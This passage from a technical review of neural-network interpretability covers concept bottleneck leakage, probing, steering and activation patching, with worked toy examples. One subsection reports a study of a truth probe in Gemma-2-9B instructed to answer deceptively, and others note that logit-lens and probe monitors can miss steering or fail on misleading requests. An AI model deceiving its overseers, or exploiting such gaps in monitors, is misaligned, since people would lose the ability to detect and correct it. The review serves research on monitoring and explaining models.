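where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's version of it, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Setting "striped" to its true value of 1 makes the model call every zebra a tiger. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts, which here is 50 percentage points.

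*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the difference between the two sides of the inequality for four designs, each trained once. The average over concepts was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept with a longer list of numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. The fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore supports an explanation only if the predictions depend on the concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also found that the stability of their own information measure depended on the classifier they used to calculate it.

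*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two more direct tests for leakage. One shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the predictions depend on what the concepts mean. The other supplies the true concepts, which should not reduce accuracy. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" bottleneck, whose concept labels come from an automatic pipeline instead of human annotators, leaked strongly.

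*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before making the prediction. In the zebra example, this stops the leak but reduces accuracy to 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage for this reason. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a list without "scales" is a poor basis for recognising reptiles. The proposed solution is to let extra information through while also training the model to predict well when given the true concepts, so that corrections still help.

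This may well produce a more useful model. But Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong, because the predictor in a strict bottleneck receives only the concepts, so they account for all its predictions, including the bad ones. Allowing leakage trades this property for accuracy.

### Outputs that are sums of concepts

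FaCT doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built image classifiers that use features from a sparse autoencoder as their concepts and calculate each output as an exact sum of the concepts' contributions. The classifiers consist of B-cos layers, whose units have no biases and compute

$$(\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\big|\cos(\mathbf{x}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})\big|^{B-1},$$

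where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input lines up with it. For any one input, the second factor is just a number. Each layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and a stack of layers can be collapsed into a single matrix for that input.

The autoencoder sits between two layers and has a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which usually no more than 32 are active at each position in the image. Later layers receive only its reconstruction. Unlike Anthropic's attribution graphs, FaCT has no error terms, so the classifier cannot use anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without one. That comparison does not include any accuracy lost by using B-cos networks instead of ordinary ones.

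Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The output score and accuracy fell faster with this ranking than when two approximate methods ranked the same concepts. At early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active on every image, which may represent an average image more than anything a person would recognise. The contributions still did better than the approximate methods when the team protected those concepts from deletion.

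Contributions that add up exactly to the output don't necessarily predict the effect of removing a concept. Take one B-cos unit with two equal weights, $B = 2$ and the input (1,1). Its output is 1.41, and each input contributes 0.71. Removing one input reduces the output to 0.50, a fall of 0.91 rather than 0.71, because the remaining input lines up less well with the weights. Integrated Gradients contributions are complete in the same sense and have the same limitation.

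### A language model trained to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution, relative to a stated family of interventions. The first is agreement. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in a logit after an intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the attribution scores predict, then

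$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \leq \xi$$

for some stated tolerance $\xi$. The B-cos unit above misses by 0.2. The second condition is validity, which requires that training covered interventions of that kind. This answers the main objection to removal tests, that they damage the input.

The team, at Guide Labs, applied these ideas to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a mask replaces random tokens and the model predicts what they were, so it has been trained on texts with missing words. The team formally defines a token's score as the fall in the logit when a mask replaces the token, which meets both conditions for removing one token. But in practice they calculate Integrated Gradients along a path from the mask to the word, and training did not include the blends of mask and word along that path. Such scores also need not match the effect of removing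 one feature, as the "both" and "either" networks showed.

For concepts, the team used other language models to build a library of 33,732 named ideas and to tag about 11 billion passages of training text with them. Just before its final layer, Steerling splits the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into three parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = \hat{\mathbf{k}} + \hat{\mathbf{u}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The first part combines the named concepts, the second combines about 100,000 unnamed concepts that emerge in training, and the third is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so every logit also splits exactly into these three parts. Removing a concept while holding everything else fixed changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution.

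This exactness would hold however badly the concepts were chosen, because the remainder makes up any difference, like the error terms in Anthropic's graphs. Training gives the concepts their meaning by penalising wrong concept predictions, sometimes substituting the correct concepts for the predicted ones, and randomly dropping the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the scores can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

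The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that adding concepts makes performance slightly worse, and that this gap does not grow with scale. But their fitted curves imply that models with concepts would eventually achieve a lower error than ordinary ones, which is hard to believe. The likely reason is that the concept components make up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which raises those models' error and makes the improvement with size look too steep.

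### Remainders and labels

By the team's measure, concepts account for 88% of Steerling's logits before instruction training and 89% after. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model whose named concepts supplied 10% and unnamed ones 80% would score 90%. Removing the part of the logits that concepts don't account for would raise the figure to 100%, but the team kept that part because removing it harmed performance too much in a small trial. Instruction training also increased the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, so one idea's contribution may be split between a named concept and an unnamed one.

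Steerling's error of 0.002 in detecting named concepts is weak evidence that it recognises the right ones, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of them, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would have an error of about 0.003.

Even a correct contribution can mislead if the concept's label is wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. To check their labels, they showed people the words most strongly associated with passages tagged with each concept. For 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the automatic labels at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people and at most 2.72 for labels taken from other concepts. This is good evidence about the concept library,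 but it doesn't test what the trained model does with the concepts.

A language model compared each label with the tokens that the concept made more likely, and gave an average score of about 3.8 out of 5. This comparison doesn't show which texts activate the concept. FaCT's concepts start without labels, and people have to infer their meaning from the images that activate them. In one study, 38 volunteers found these concepts easier to interpret than the channels of a B-cos network, but gave some of the concepts low scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation can still involve concepts nobody understands.

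Another check is to push the model's hidden states towards a concept and see whether its text changes accordingly. After Steerling's initial training, pushing raised the concept's average presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a two-point scale, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the team pushed. The team attributed this to the lack of such pushes in training, which violates their own validity condition. Further training that included them raised the average to 1.25.

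### When a readable model will do

For tables of meaningful features, such as loan applications or criminal records, Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Interpretable models take more expert time and often more computation, but this extra work is small compared with the harm of a wrong decision about bail.

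Rudin suggested banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task. That is sensible even without a law, since a lender can't know how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model unless it tries one.

Nobody has a comparable alternative for open-ended language. The strongest general models are ordinary networks, which companies train to perform well without requiring their internal states to be interpretable. Steerling required a concept library and tags for more than a trillion tokens, and it still performs worse than several open models of its size, which are far from the strongest available. Its concepts mostly describe what a text is about rather than steps of reasoning, and the model uses them only after the rest of the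 network has computed $\mathbf{h}$. Explaining how the network computed that hidden state still requires applying a separate explanation method to the earlier layers.

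## Reading information from hidden states and testing whether it is used

Most networks have no named concepts built in, so researchers have to examine the hidden states after training to learn what they contain. The usual tool is a probe, which can show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

### Training a probe

Researchers run the network on inputs whose labels they know, such as words with their parts of speech, and record the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the label from $\mathbf{h}$, leaving the network's own parameters alone. A linear probe computes

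$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = \mathrm{softmax}(A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}),$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The probe's score is its accuracy on inputs held back from training. If that is well above the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label, then weighted sums of the hidden values predict the label on inputs of this kind. The sums may still track something that merely accompanies the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

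Even a probe that reads the right property may rely on hidden values that have no effect on the output. Suppose we add a second hidden unit to the "both" network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which copies $x_1$, and has an output weight of zero.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Original hidden unit | Added unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
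| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe on the two hidden units reads $x_1$ perfectly from the copy, and ablating the copy changes none of the outputs. But the output still depends on $x_1$ through the original unit. At (1,1), switching $x_1$ off changes the output from 1 to 0. The ablation therefore shows only that the network doesn't use this copy.

A language model's hidden state can also contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) used prompts that assign one word to a first key and another word to a second key, with filler text in between, and then ask for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer of the small model Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right word in 74% of the trials in which the model gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, compared with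 about 2% by chance. Like the probe, the model's output layer takes weighted sums of that hidden state, after rescaling it, so the right answer was available in the same numbers that produced the wrong one but had too little influence on the output.

### Control tasks

A probe with many parameters might also succeed by learning the labelling task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and training the probe to predict those tags. The network cannot have encoded these tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

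One study tested probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. Some of the probes were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with a hidden layer of their own.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

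The large MLP was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe and far better at memorising random tags. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy may therefore only mean that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, not that it represents part of speech better.

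Other researchers compare a probe's score on the trained network with its score on an untrained one. Neither control tests whether the network uses the property. A probe needs only one weight to read the unused copy of $x_1$, so there would be no reason to suspect it of memorising.

### What the input already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. A network computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does:

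$$I(Z; S) \geq I(Z; R).$$

Here $Z$ is the property, $S$ is the sentence, $R$ is its hidden states, and $I$ is information, as before. Two different sentences will almost never produce the same hidden states, so a strong enough probe could recover the sentence from the hidden states and then compute the property, which makes the two sides equal. We would therefore learn only about language from a perfect probe, not about the network.

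They argued that researchers who want to estimate $I(Z;R)$ should choose the most accurate probe, however complex, because each probe gives a lower bound on the information and a better probe gives a higher one. They also objected to control tasks. A word's random tag is the same in every context, so the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Real parts of speech can depend on context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Preferring probes that do badly on control tasks also penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

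Their experiments also show the limits of the theory. They compared BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In six of eleven languages, their probes extracted no more information about part of speech from BERT than from fastText, and usually less. Perfect probes could not give that result, because BERT's hidden states identify the word as well as its context. The shortfall must come from the difficulty of learning to extract the information from limited data.

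Probing can still measure how easily a simple probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues reached the same conclusion, though they didn't propose a measure. For example, a layer that only copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ contains everything needed to tell whether exactly one input is on, but a linear probe can be right on at most three of the four cases, while a small MLP can be right on all four. The linear probe's failure is informative about the network because a unit in the next layer that thresholds a single weighted sum could not make the distinction either. *Before the Choice* (2026) defends probing in these terms, arguing that the input to a deterministic model already fixes its hidden states and that the aim is to find out how the model represents and organises the information.

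A linear probe therefore suits questions about what the next layer could easily use, while a strong probe suits a search for anything a monitor might exploit. When a probe fails, the hidden state may still contain the information. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), probes did poorly when they had to report the content of any requested cell in a grid. The paper treats this result as inconclusive, partly because a linear probe reads the same part of the hidden state whichever cell is requested.

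### Removing a property and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from the hidden states. They trained a linear probe, deleted the part of every hidden state that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the commonest label. For a probe with a single list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, each round replaces

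$$\mathbf{h} \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The network then finishes its computation from the altered hidden state. Deleting any directions might disrupt that computation, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

They applied this to BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word at each position correctly about 94% of the time. (The words were visible, which made this easy.)

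| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

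Probes could read phrase boundaries well from the hidden states, but removing that information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more than removing random directions did. The loss of that information seems to explain most of the drop, because accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the part of speech separately and retrained the final step.

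The result for phrase boundaries is less clear when BERT guesses a hidden word, the task it was trained for. Removing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal reduced it to 57.3%, which suggests a small effect. The experiment also tests only what happens after the last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a property's probe accuracy doesn't correlate with its importance, but they tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation.

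### Complete and selective removal

A test that removes a property from a hidden state to see whether the network uses it can mislead in two ways. If the removal is incomplete, the network may use what remains, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the property is unimportant. If the removal also removes other information, the output may change because of that loss instead.

The "both" network with its added unit shows how hard it can be to avoid both errors. A first round of removal deletes the copy of $x_1$ and leaves the output unchanged. But the original hidden unit still predicts $x_1$ in three of the four cases, so the removal is incomplete. A second round deletes that unit too, and the output becomes 0 for every input. This completes the removal but also destroys all information about $x_2$. The random control is uninformative here, because deleting any two directions from a two-unit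 layer deletes everything. Elazar and colleagues had nearly the same problem with the grammatical relations between words, where the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.1%, but random removal also reduced it to 12.3%.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error in BERT. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They altered the hidden state to switch or remove the subject's number (singular or plural), then read the altered state with separately trained probes. Completeness $C$ measures how close the reading of the subject's number came to its target, which was the opposite number for a switch and an even split for a removal. Selectivity $S$ measures how little the reading of the other noun's number changed.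 Hewitt and Liang use the word "selectivity" in an unrelated sense. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is high only when both are high.

| Method, at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear removal method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, a linear change to the opposite number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
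| FGSM, a nonlinear change to the opposite number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep used the same trained classifiers as the repeated removal method, so the difference comes from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has a grammatical number, so a hidden state with number removed corresponds to no sentence. The probes had never seen such states and may have misread them. If so, the low completeness scores overstate how much information survived. The scores are still a reason for caution about the phrase-boundary result. Elazar and colleagues checked that linear probes could no longer read the property, but a network can also use information in nonlinear form. In the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, nonlinear changes were more reliable than linear ones.

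*LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that erases all linearly readable information about a property in one step, and used it to repeat the amnesic experiment on BERT. The older method left part of speech readable even after 20 rounds that deleted hundreds of directions. With the new method, removing part of speech had the most effect in layer 11, although linear probes read it best at earlier layers.

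Probe accuracy was an even worse guide to where the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B used information. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe read the tested property with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but intervening had an effect mainly around layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, a probe could read the property only at certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

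### A truth probe in Gemma

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for used and unused information within a single probe. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A linear probe at layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely they lined up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though this was more than the two or three expected by chance.

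They then ablated groups of features and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 features high on both lists | 12% |
| 16 features highest on the probe list | 6% |
| 16 features highest on the sensitivity list | 5% |
| 16 random features | 1% |
| 54 features high on both lists | 27% |
| The probe's entire direction | 18% |

The paper's summary compares "up to" 27% for shared features with 6% for features found only by the probe and 1% for random ones. The fair comparison, with 16 features in each group, is 12%, 6% and 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, in groups of 28, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The order of the three groups stays the same, but the advantage of shared features is smaller than the summary suggests.

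The title also suggests a sharper split than the results show. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model uses at least part of the information the probe reads. Features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activation strength flipped 17.6%, again in a group of 16. The probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the important features.

The evidence that these features represent truth is weaker. In one test, ablating the shared features flipped 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). Features that only favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern. Tiwari and colleagues say they have shown control over the answer in this setting, not a general mechanism for deception.

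### Steering where the logit lens finds nothing

A network's behaviour can also depend on information that a reading method misses. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions in a hidden state that make a language model perform a task. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged the hidden states from 15 prompts that included worked examples and subtracted the average from 15 prompts that did not. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of this vector to the hidden state of a new prompt,

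$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{examples}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{no examples}}\big),$$

steers the model towards the task without showing it any examples.

Nadaf read the hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between. The lens produces a ranking of next tokens and needs no training. Nadaf counted a reading as correct if the first token of the right answer was among the top ten.

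Steering and reading with the lens both passed a threshold of 10% accuracy in 58 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. In ten combinations, steering passed but the lens failed at every layer. For capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering reached 88% accuracy while the lens never exceeded 6%. In three combinations, the lens passed but steering failed.

One reason for such a gap is that, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* notes, an intermediate hidden state is not yet in the form that the output layer normally receives. The vector may also represent the task, leaving later layers to compute the answer, whereas the lens is used to look for the answer itself. Nadaf applied the lens to function vectors with over 90% steering accuracy and got incoherent lists of tokens, which fits this explanation.

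Rescaling the hidden states at each layer before applying the lens made almost no difference. An MLP probe, checked against a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, closed part of the gap by recovering the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in Gemma, the lens scored 8%, while the MLP scored 91% on the real task and 35% on the control.

Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them are about the colour of objects. There are so few colours that ten guesses usually include the right one, so the control probe scored at least 88% on these cases. A real probe could hardly beat that, so the three cases are weak evidence either way. One of the remaining two is about synonyms, and its probe had only about 70 words to learn from.

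Part of the original gap between steering and the logit lens may also come from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. For capital cities in Llama, even after steering, the lens found the right token less than 8% of the time at any layer, including the last, where it gives the model's own output. The experiments show that function vectors can steer models and that a monitor relying on the logit lens may miss this, but they are weaker evidence that the information is unreadable.

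### Detection and claims about computation

A monitor that flags likely errors only needs information it can read, even if the network doesn't use that information. It can read $x_1$ perfectly from the unused copy as long as the network's weights stay the same. Further training could remove the copy without changing any output, for example through weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights.

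A detector also has to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to read from hidden states which capabilities a user's request calls for. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 94% on ordinary requests but 60% on 220 requests with misleading wording. The accuracy of classifiers that used only the text fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. The probe therefore read more than the surface cues those classifiers used, but testing it only on ordinary requests would have greatly overstated its accuracy on misleading ones.

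Hidden states sometimes add little to what a reader could learn from the model's written reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt drawn at random, the probe scored the correct one higher 81% of the time. A classifier using eleven simple features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, did so 77% to 78% of the time.

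The same study shows how much a reading can depend on the probe. For the larger of its two models, the researchers paired failed attempts that one step had made unrecoverable with failed attempts that could still have succeeded if the model had tried again. The probe for correctness scored the unrecoverable attempt higher in 76% of pairs. A second probe, with different training labels and a different design, did so in only 40% of pairs on the same hidden states, so neither score is simply the model's confidence.

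To show that a network uses a property in its computation, researchers have to intervene on it. They can remove the property, change it to its opposite, or use activation patching, which replaces a hidden value with the value from another run. They also need random controls and a check on what else the change affected. Because probing involves no intervention, Barez and colleagues do not count it alone as mechanistic interpretability. In the Gemma experiment, the probe is evidence that layer 20 distinguishes true statements from false ones under deceptive instructions, and the ablation is evidence that removing the probe's direction changes about 18% of the answers. Neither result supports the claim that this direction is how the model decides what to answer, since the other 82% of answers stayed the same without it.

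## Testing an account of the mechanism by intervening on it

An account of a mechanism names the parts of a network that produce a behaviour and describes what each part does. It predicts how changing a particular hidden value will change the output, and researchers can check the prediction by making the change.

### Ablation and patching

An ablation replaces a hidden value with one meant to carry no information, usually zero or the average over many inputs. Activation patching takes the replacement from the same network's run on another input. The two inputs usually differ in one respect, such as a name in a sentence, so the patch tests whether the component carries that difference. Either way, the rest of the network computes its output from the altered value. For a set of components $S$, Barez and colleagues define the effect as

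$$s_S(\mathbf{x}) = M\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big) - M\big(f(\mathbf{x}_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big),$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement and $M$ measures the behaviour, for example as the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one.

Patching can distinguish networks that behave identically. A variant of the "either" network, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, computes $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ using one hidden unit and a direct connection from $x_1$ to the output. The variant has the same four outputs as the original.

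| Input | Output of both networks | Hidden value, "either" network | Hidden value, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we run both networks on (1,1) but replace the hidden value with the one from (0,1). In the "either" network, the hidden value is 0 for both inputs, so the output is still 1. In the variant, the hidden value changes from 0 to 1, and the output becomes 2. Comparing the networks' outputs on the four inputs would not reveal this difference.

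Patching components one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow in a large model. A cheaper method estimates the effects from gradients:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\,(h - \tilde{h}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component or connection. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, so it can fail as a plain gradient can. At (1,1), replacing both inputs to the "either" network's hidden unit with those from (0,0) lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1,1) is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. A refinement called EAP-IG reduces such errors by averaging gradients at points between the two sets of values, as Integrated Gradients does.

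### Finding and scoring a circuit

One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. After the text A B C A B, a language model should predict C. According to Barez and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues explained this in 2021 in a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C stores the fact that B came before it. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position after the first B, which holds C, and raises the logit for C. In larger models, the same behaviour involves more components.

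Researchers have automated much of the search for circuits. A method called ACDC starts with all the connections in a network and works backwards from the output. It patches each connection with its value from an altered input and deletes the connection if this changes the output by less than a threshold. The resulting circuit depends on the threshold and on the order of the deletions. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed while preserving the behaviour. They usually find smaller circuits, but the results vary with the training settings.

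A good circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, and the behaviour fails without it. Barez and colleagues score these two properties as

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{circuit only})}{M(\text{whole network})}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{whole network})},$$

with each $M$ averaged over inputs. "Circuit only" means that replacement values stand in for everything outside the circuit. The whole network gets a perfect sufficiency score, so researchers also need to check that every part of the circuit is needed. Take the "both" network with its unused copy of $x_1$. At (1,1), a circuit made of both hidden units scores 1 on sufficiency and necessity, although one of the units does nothing. Removing the units one at a time exposes the idle one.

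Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and measuring how ablating the circuit affects other behaviours. A component that every behaviour relies on will look necessary for whichever one a researcher is studying.

### Matching an algorithm to hidden values

These scores show which parts matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a claim about the computation. Researchers write the proposed mechanism as a high-level algorithm with its own intermediate variables, and match each variable to a place in the network. Changing a variable in the algorithm must then have the same effect as changing the matching hidden values. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

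$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives all the resulting values, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

Researchers run the network on one input while swapping in hidden values from a run on another, then compare the output with what the proposed algorithm predicts for the same swap. The share of swaps that the algorithm predicts correctly is its interchange intervention accuracy.

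Two algorithms could explain how a network detects that at least one input is on. The "neither" algorithm works out whether both inputs are off, and answers yes unless they are. The "$x_2$ alone" algorithm works out whether $x_2$ is on while $x_1$ is off, and answers yes if that is so or if $x_1$ is on. Each has one intermediate variable, which we can match to a network's hidden unit. With four inputs to run and four sources for the hidden value, there are 16 possible swaps. If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the algorithms predict this many correctly:

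| | "Neither" algorithm | "$x_2$ alone" algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| "Either" network | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Variant | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Trained networks rarely store one variable in one unit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained to say whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects were the same in both pairs or different in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons until they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to a combination of neurons. Distributed alignment search learns such rotations by gradient descent, using swaps as its training data.

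### Side effects of intervening

A network can compensate for an ablation. Suppose one unit computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, a second computes $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - u)$, and the output is $u + v$. Normally $u$ supplies the whole output and $v$ is 0. If we set $u$ to 0, $v$ takes the value $u$ had and the output doesn't change, so $u$ appears unimportant. Wang and colleagues found this kind of backup in GPT-2 in 2022. They were studying how the model completes sentences that introduce two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. When they ablated the heads that copy the recipient's name to the output, other heads took over the copying.

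Ablating $u$ and $v$ together exposes the dependence, so one remedy is to ablate combinations of components. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so nobody can try them all in a large network. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as one reason circuits seldom pass a strict test of necessity.

Interventions can also put a network in a state that no input produces. Interchange tests use only values that occur on real inputs, but they can combine those values in new ways. In the variant, a hidden value of 1 and $x_1 = 1$ each occur on real inputs but never together, so the patched network gave an output of 2, which it never gives otherwise. The patch correctly shows how the variant works, but in a state the variant never reaches without intervention.

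An intervention can make an inactive component look important. In the network with the backup unit, setting $v$ to 1 raises the output, although $v$ is 0 on every input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to distributed alignment search, because its interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. That is a good defence for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pathway without intervention. Some large models send each token through only a few of many interchangeable blocks called experts. In these models, a patch can change which experts later layers select, which makes its direct effect hard to isolate.

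The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. At (1,1), the hidden unit of the "either" network has the value 0.

| Replacement for the hidden value | New output | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the four inputs (0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
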